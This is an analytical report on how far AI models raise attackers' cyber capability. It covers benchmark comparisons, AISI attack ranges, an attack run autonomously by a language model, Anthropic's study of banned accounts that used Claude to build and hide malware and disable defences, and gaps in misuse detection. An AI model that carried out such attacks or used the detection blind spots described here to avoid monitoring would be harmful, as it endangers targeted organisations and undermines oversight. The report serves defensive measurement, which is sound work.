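Even a perfect test of what a model can do would not be enough to measure uplift, which also depends on what attackers could achieve with the best alternative. Sceptics of Mythos pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on many benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks to compare the models. It put the released version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the same trend. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about.

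The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

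The best comparison with existing tools comes from curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than the earlier tools. A comparison with no AI at all would have credited the new model with any flaws the older scanners had already found. This is a single case involving defenders, but attackers can also use older models.

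### From the laboratory to real attacks

An AI model first completed AISI's 32-step range in April 2026. The JADEPUFFER attack, which a language model ran by itself, followed in July. The number of attacks lagged further behind. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued security fixes at record rates, but Martin reports that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

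Attackers also have to get hold of capable models. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the models' safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. Open-weight models are a better guide to what attackers can use freely, and in July AISI and its American counterpart tested one, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a 32-step company-network test in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It failed all 41 tasks in a test of building the most serious kind of browser attack, while the best closed models succeeded on about twenty. The NCSC expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber capability during 2027.

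On 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blamed freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true, because AI-assisted attacks can multiply while the total grows much less if attackers who used to work by hand switch to agents.

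The NCSC's account closely matches Microsoft's. It found no new weaknesses among those that attackers were exploiting, and it thought that the agents' tools gave attackers no capability they didn't already have. Yet it described the attack software as contributing to "an uplift in capability", because agents work faster than people without such software, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and are cheap to run in large numbers. This compares attacking with and without AI, but the NCSC gave no figures for the difference. It named ARTEX, the software in Microsoft's October report on Storm-0940, as the predominant tool, so the two organisations were probably describing parts of the same wave of attacks.

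In 2025 the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and so increase attacks on systems that nobody had updated. Coker reports that in Microsoft's 2026 figures, break-ins through internet-facing applications rose from 15% to 24% of incidents in a year. That fits the forecast, but the figures include attackers who didn't use AI, and the share would also have risen if other kinds of attack had become rarer.

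### Using misuse reports to choose tests

Observed misuse can also help researchers decide what to test. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) divided attacks into stages and compared real cases, including some from Microsoft's February 2024 post, with the benchmarks available for each stage. They found that most AI-driven attacks on software still existed only in research, while phishing and other attacks on people were already happening on a large scale. Several middle stages, such as getting into a system and controlling it afterwards, had reports of real use but very few good tests.

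The method depends on reading the cases correctly. Guo and colleagues count Forest Blizzard's interest in satellites as "active scanning", which means probing a target's systems, but Microsoft had described only research into satellite communications and radar imaging. Guo and colleagues also warn that most incident reports disclose the final damage and not the steps that led to it, which hides where AI helped. A tester who chose tasks from such reports alone would miss those steps.

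Since April, AISI has planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and it intends to track how AI-driven attack campaigns perform against real systems. The NCSC's finding that current attacks are noisy is a good reason to test detection next, especially since the agency warns that future attack software may be built for stealth.

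## What can observed misuse show about uplift, and what does it miss?

Observed misuse is malicious use of an AI system that a company or investigator has detected and attributed to someone. One well-documented case proves that a real attacker tried to use AI in a particular way. A laboratory test can't prove this, because attackers may not bother with everything a model can do.

A large collection of cases also shows which tasks attackers give to AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted what the users had done with the company's Claude models into the categories of MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour.

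| Task | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these users were building and hiding their tools with Claude, and few used it to find their way around a network they had already entered. Reading only about the famous cases, in which agents carried out the break-in, would give a different impression. But the table doesn't show how much any of these users gained.

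### The cases nobody detects

Microsoft's 2024 findings leave out unknown attackers and anyone using open-weight models. Even a known group may split its work between providers. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation, so a provider may see only the most innocent part of it.

Companies also choose which detected cases to publish. From a larger number of banned accounts, Guru and colleagues selected the 832 that had enough detail to classify. That probably left out many people who asked a question or two and gave up, in which case the typical banned user did less with Claude than the typical user in the study.

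A rising count of detected operations that used AI is hard to interpret. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 operations in a year, and investigators detect 30 of the 300 that use AI. The next year, investigators detect 60 that use AI.

| | Operations that use AI | Share detected | Detected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Second year, if use doubled | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| Second year, if detection doubled | 300 | 20% | 60 |

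The public sees only the last column. Use could even have fallen to 200 operations if investigators had become good enough to catch 30% of them. In their most striking result, Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

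Detected misuse is good evidence of the minimum number of operations that used AI. If investigators have correctly identified 30 cases, at least 30 operations used AI, however many they missed. But because they may have missed many, a low count is poor evidence that attackers rarely use AI.

### What the attacker would have done without AI

A log of prompts doesn't record what the attacker would have done without a model. In 2024 Microsoft reported that Emerald Sleet, the North Korean group, had asked a model about Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool. The flaw had been public since 2022, so the group could have read about it elsewhere. In March 2026 Microsoft wrote that models help attackers understand such flaws more efficiently than manual research does. That is plausible, but Microsoft gave no measurement of the time saved.

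Guru and colleagues also give each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points are for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how far the model could help and through which interface, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. They use the scores to discuss which attackers got the most uplift, but the scores don't measure uplift. An expert who could manage without Claude gets more points for skill than a beginner who couldn't, although the beginner may gain more from using it. Guru and colleagues found that leaving out the skill component barely changed the ranking, which answers this objection, but they still had no similar attackers working without Claude to compare with.

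The best argument for using logs to judge uplift is that they can show what an attacker doesn't know. Someone who needs a model to explain each basic step, and then uses its answers inside a victim's network, probably could not have done the work alone. Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skilled users doing such work inside victims' networks in the second half of the year they studied. It remains unclear whether those users would otherwise have given up, or would have hired someone or bought a ready-made tool.

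Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report did include one comparison, between AI-automated and standard phishing emails. According to Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025), recipients clicked on 54% of the AI-automated emails and 12% of the standard ones, although email filters were equally likely to block both kinds. That difference is large, but standard phishing emails are a weak baseline. For a state group, the uplift would be the gain over emails that its own staff had carefully written for each target, which could be much smaller.

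### Findings about old models

Salmon Typhoon, one of the two Chinese groups in the 2024 post, made its requests in 2023, and OpenAI was assessing GPT-4 when it judged that its models gave attackers little help. Models have since completed whole simulated attacks by themselves. The 2024 findings are evidence of what those groups did with the models of the time, but almost no evidence of what the same groups could do now.

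More recent findings go out of date quickly too. Guru and colleagues' data end in March 2026, a month before Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one of those simulated attacks. They studied misuse of generally available models and point to Mythos Preview as a sign of what is coming. Attackers won't have to wait long for a similar model they can run themselves. According to Microsoft's summary of its 2026 report, open-weight models are only about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks.

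Attackers' habits seem to change more slowly than the models do. In Guru and colleagues' data, the most common techniques stayed much the same all year, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Activity shifted somewhat towards live operations, with tool development falling by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while searching for user accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%. An old report may therefore still be a fair guide to what attackers want help with, even when it badly understates how good the help has become.

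### Why phishing's rise from 7% to 23% doesn't measure AI's effect

Statistics on all break-ins avoid one of these problems, because they include attackers whose use of AI nobody noticed. Coker, a journalist, reports that in Microsoft's 2026 figures attackers got in through phishing in 23% of incidents, up from 7% the year before, and that the rise is "likely partly due to" generative AI. The article does not attribute that explanation to Microsoft. In its own list of takeaways, Microsoft wrote that phishing and similar techniques "remain effective even as AI changes their speed, scale, and personalization", but that statement does not explain why phishing's share rose.

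Over the same year, Coker writes, "social engineering overall" fell from 15% to 7%. Social engineering means manipulating people into giving an attacker what he wants, and the term normally covers phishing. Here it must refer only to other kinds of deception, because phishing alone made up 23% of incidents. Together, the two categories rose from 22% to 30%, a much smaller increase than the tripling in phishing.

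Even that rise is uncertain. The 2026 edition uses the year to June 2025 as its baseline, but its shares for that year differ from those in the 2025 edition (Microsoft, 2025).

| Period and source | Phishing | Other social engineering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2024, chart in the 2025 edition | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| Year to June 2025, chart in the 2025 edition | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Year to June 2025, text of the 2025 edition | not given | not given | 28% |
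| Year to June 2025, baseline for the 2026 edition | 7% | 15% | 22% |
| Year to June 2026, 2026 edition | 23% | 7% | 30% |

Microsoft has three figures for the two categories combined in the same year, 16%, 22% and 28%. The chart in the 2025 edition includes the 20% of cases in which investigators did not identify how attackers got in. Leaving those cases out would raise 16% to 20%, which explains only part of the gap. The rest may come from different sets of incidents or different rules for classifying them. For example, if investigators began to count some fake support calls as phishing, the share for phishing would rise and the share for other social engineering would fall, even if attackers changed nothing.

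Even if the categories stay the same, one category's share can rise because another has shrunk. In another invented example, a company investigates 100 break-ins, 7 of which began with phishing. The next year its customers fix their software faster, and it investigates only 30 break-ins, 7 of which began with phishing. Phishing's share has risen from 7% to 23%, although the number of phishing cases is the same.

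Cisco Talos, a security team that investigates break-ins for its clients, saw something similar. Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026) reports that, during a wave of attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint software, attackers got in through internet-facing applications in 62% of the team's cases. That share fell to 18% by the first quarter of 2026, which Talos attributed to emergency fixes and better detection. Phishing again became the most common way in, and Cisco Talos (2026) reports that it accounted for over a third of the cases where investigators could tell how the attacker got in.

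In the next quarter, Cisco Talos found phishing in over half of its cases. Yet between the same two quarters, the number of phishing emails Microsoft detected fell from 8.3 billion (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026) to 7.6 billion (KnowBe4, *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026*, 2026). The figures don't conflict, because Talos counts break-ins and Microsoft counts emails, but treating each as a measure of AI's effect would lead to opposite conclusions.

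Totals can also hide a real effect. Microsoft's chart shows phishing's share falling from 8% to 6% in the year to June 2025, but the same edition reported that AI-automated emails got more than four times as many clicks as standard ones. The International AI Safety Report was right to leave open whether AI had increased attacks overall. To get closer to an answer from incident data, investigators would have to record which attackers used AI and compare them with similar attackers who didn't.

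### The same cases, cited again and again

In its March 2026 post, Microsoft reused Emerald Sleet's question about Follina as an example of how attackers research software flaws. It mentioned the collaboration with OpenAI but gave no date, so a reader could easily mistake a case published two years earlier for a new one.

Other cases appear in more than one report. Microsoft's chronology of increasingly autonomous attacks includes Sysdig's JADEPUFFER case and Anthropic's 2025 espionage case, which is also among Guru and colleagues' 832 accounts. Guru and colleagues gave eleven months of their data to the telecoms company Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches, then added a twelfth month for their own publication. The results that Verizon and Anthropic share therefore come from one dataset and are not independent evidence.

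An organisation can reasonably reuse a good case from another's report, and sometimes it adds its own evidence. Microsoft did this with JADEPUFFER, reporting similar intrusions that it had seen itself. Readers need to check whether two reports describe different attacks before counting them as agreement.

### Commercial interests and closed logs

Microsoft sells security products and was OpenAI's partner when they published the 2024 findings. Microsoft used the same post to promote Copilot for Security, its AI assistant for defenders. In *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use...*, Bajak (2024) gathered reactions for the Associated Press that day. Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, asked why companies didn't make their models more secure instead of "selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". Amit Yoran, head of the security company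 Tenable, thought it obvious that attackers were using language models and blamed the decision to release them. Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, saw no immediately obvious threat but expected AI to become one of the most powerful weapons in every state's military.

None of the three disputed Microsoft's findings. McGraw and Yoran objected to how AI companies behave, but a company can describe a problem accurately and still profit from it. Virtualization Review made a similar point about the 2025 edition. It called Microsoft's advice that AI-powered defence is essential "suspect" because the company was promoting its own AI security product.

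It is hard to say which way these interests would distort the findings. In 2024 Microsoft sold security products, so it stood to gain from customers' worry, but it had also invested in a language model, which gave it a reason to reassure them. Readers can't check the evidence, because the companies don't release the prompts and account records, but they can give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. In 2026, for example, while Microsoft was urging customers to buy AI defences, it acknowledged that volumes of AI-orchestrated activity remained low.

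Company data is still worth using, mainly because there is little to replace it. Microsoft (2026) says it processes more than 165 trillion security signals a day. Virtualization Review, though suspicious, says very few other organisations have such a comprehensive view. Disclosure can also embarrass the company that makes it. Anthropic, for example, had to say that spies had used its coding agent and that 80% of the accounts in its 2026 study had misused the same product.

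### What better reports would contain

Anthropic's 2026 study is more informative than the 2024 posts. Guru and colleagues report the number of accounts (832), the period, why they chose those accounts and how often each technique appeared, and they explain how their risk score works. But they don't say how many accounts Anthropic banned in total or how many people used its models. With those totals, readers could tell whether malicious use had grown faster than ordinary use, and what share of the banned accounts the 832 made up.

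Reports should also say how each case came to light. Guru and colleagues write that automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts they describe, but they don't say how many each found or how many both found. The overlap would help to estimate how many cases both had missed. In the invented example with 300 operations that use AI, suppose investigators following known attackers find 30, a filter that scans prompts finds 40, and 4 operations are on both lists. The investigators found 4 of the filter's 40, or 10%. If they find 10% of all such operations, their 30 cases imply a total of about 300. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate would be too low if careless attackers were easy to catch by either method, and it would leave out attackers running their own models, whose prompts no provider can scan.

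Outcomes matter more for measuring uplift than anything in the prompts. Guru and colleagues' impact score combines actual and potential harm, which is reasonable for deciding whom to ban but not for measuring results. A better report would state separately whether the attacker got in, how long it took and what damage followed. It would also count failures, including refused requests, code that didn't work and targets that weren't breached, because nobody can calculate a success rate, with or without AI, unless failures are counted.

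Companies also need to record how much the AI did by itself. The espionage group in Anthropic's study used 30 techniques, and dozens of accounts rated medium risk each used about as many. The group still got the maximum score of 100 because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of the attack in sequence. MITRE's catalogue had no category for that, and Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for it.

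Anthropic has published its results as an interactive map with the identifying details removed. Outsiders can explore the map but can't check the judgements behind it, including Claude's grading of the attackers' skill from their prompts. Publishing the logs would expose private information and teach attackers how to avoid detection. A company could instead let outside researchers examine a random sample of the logs under confidentiality, classify the cases without seeing the company's labels, and publish how often they disagreed with the company.
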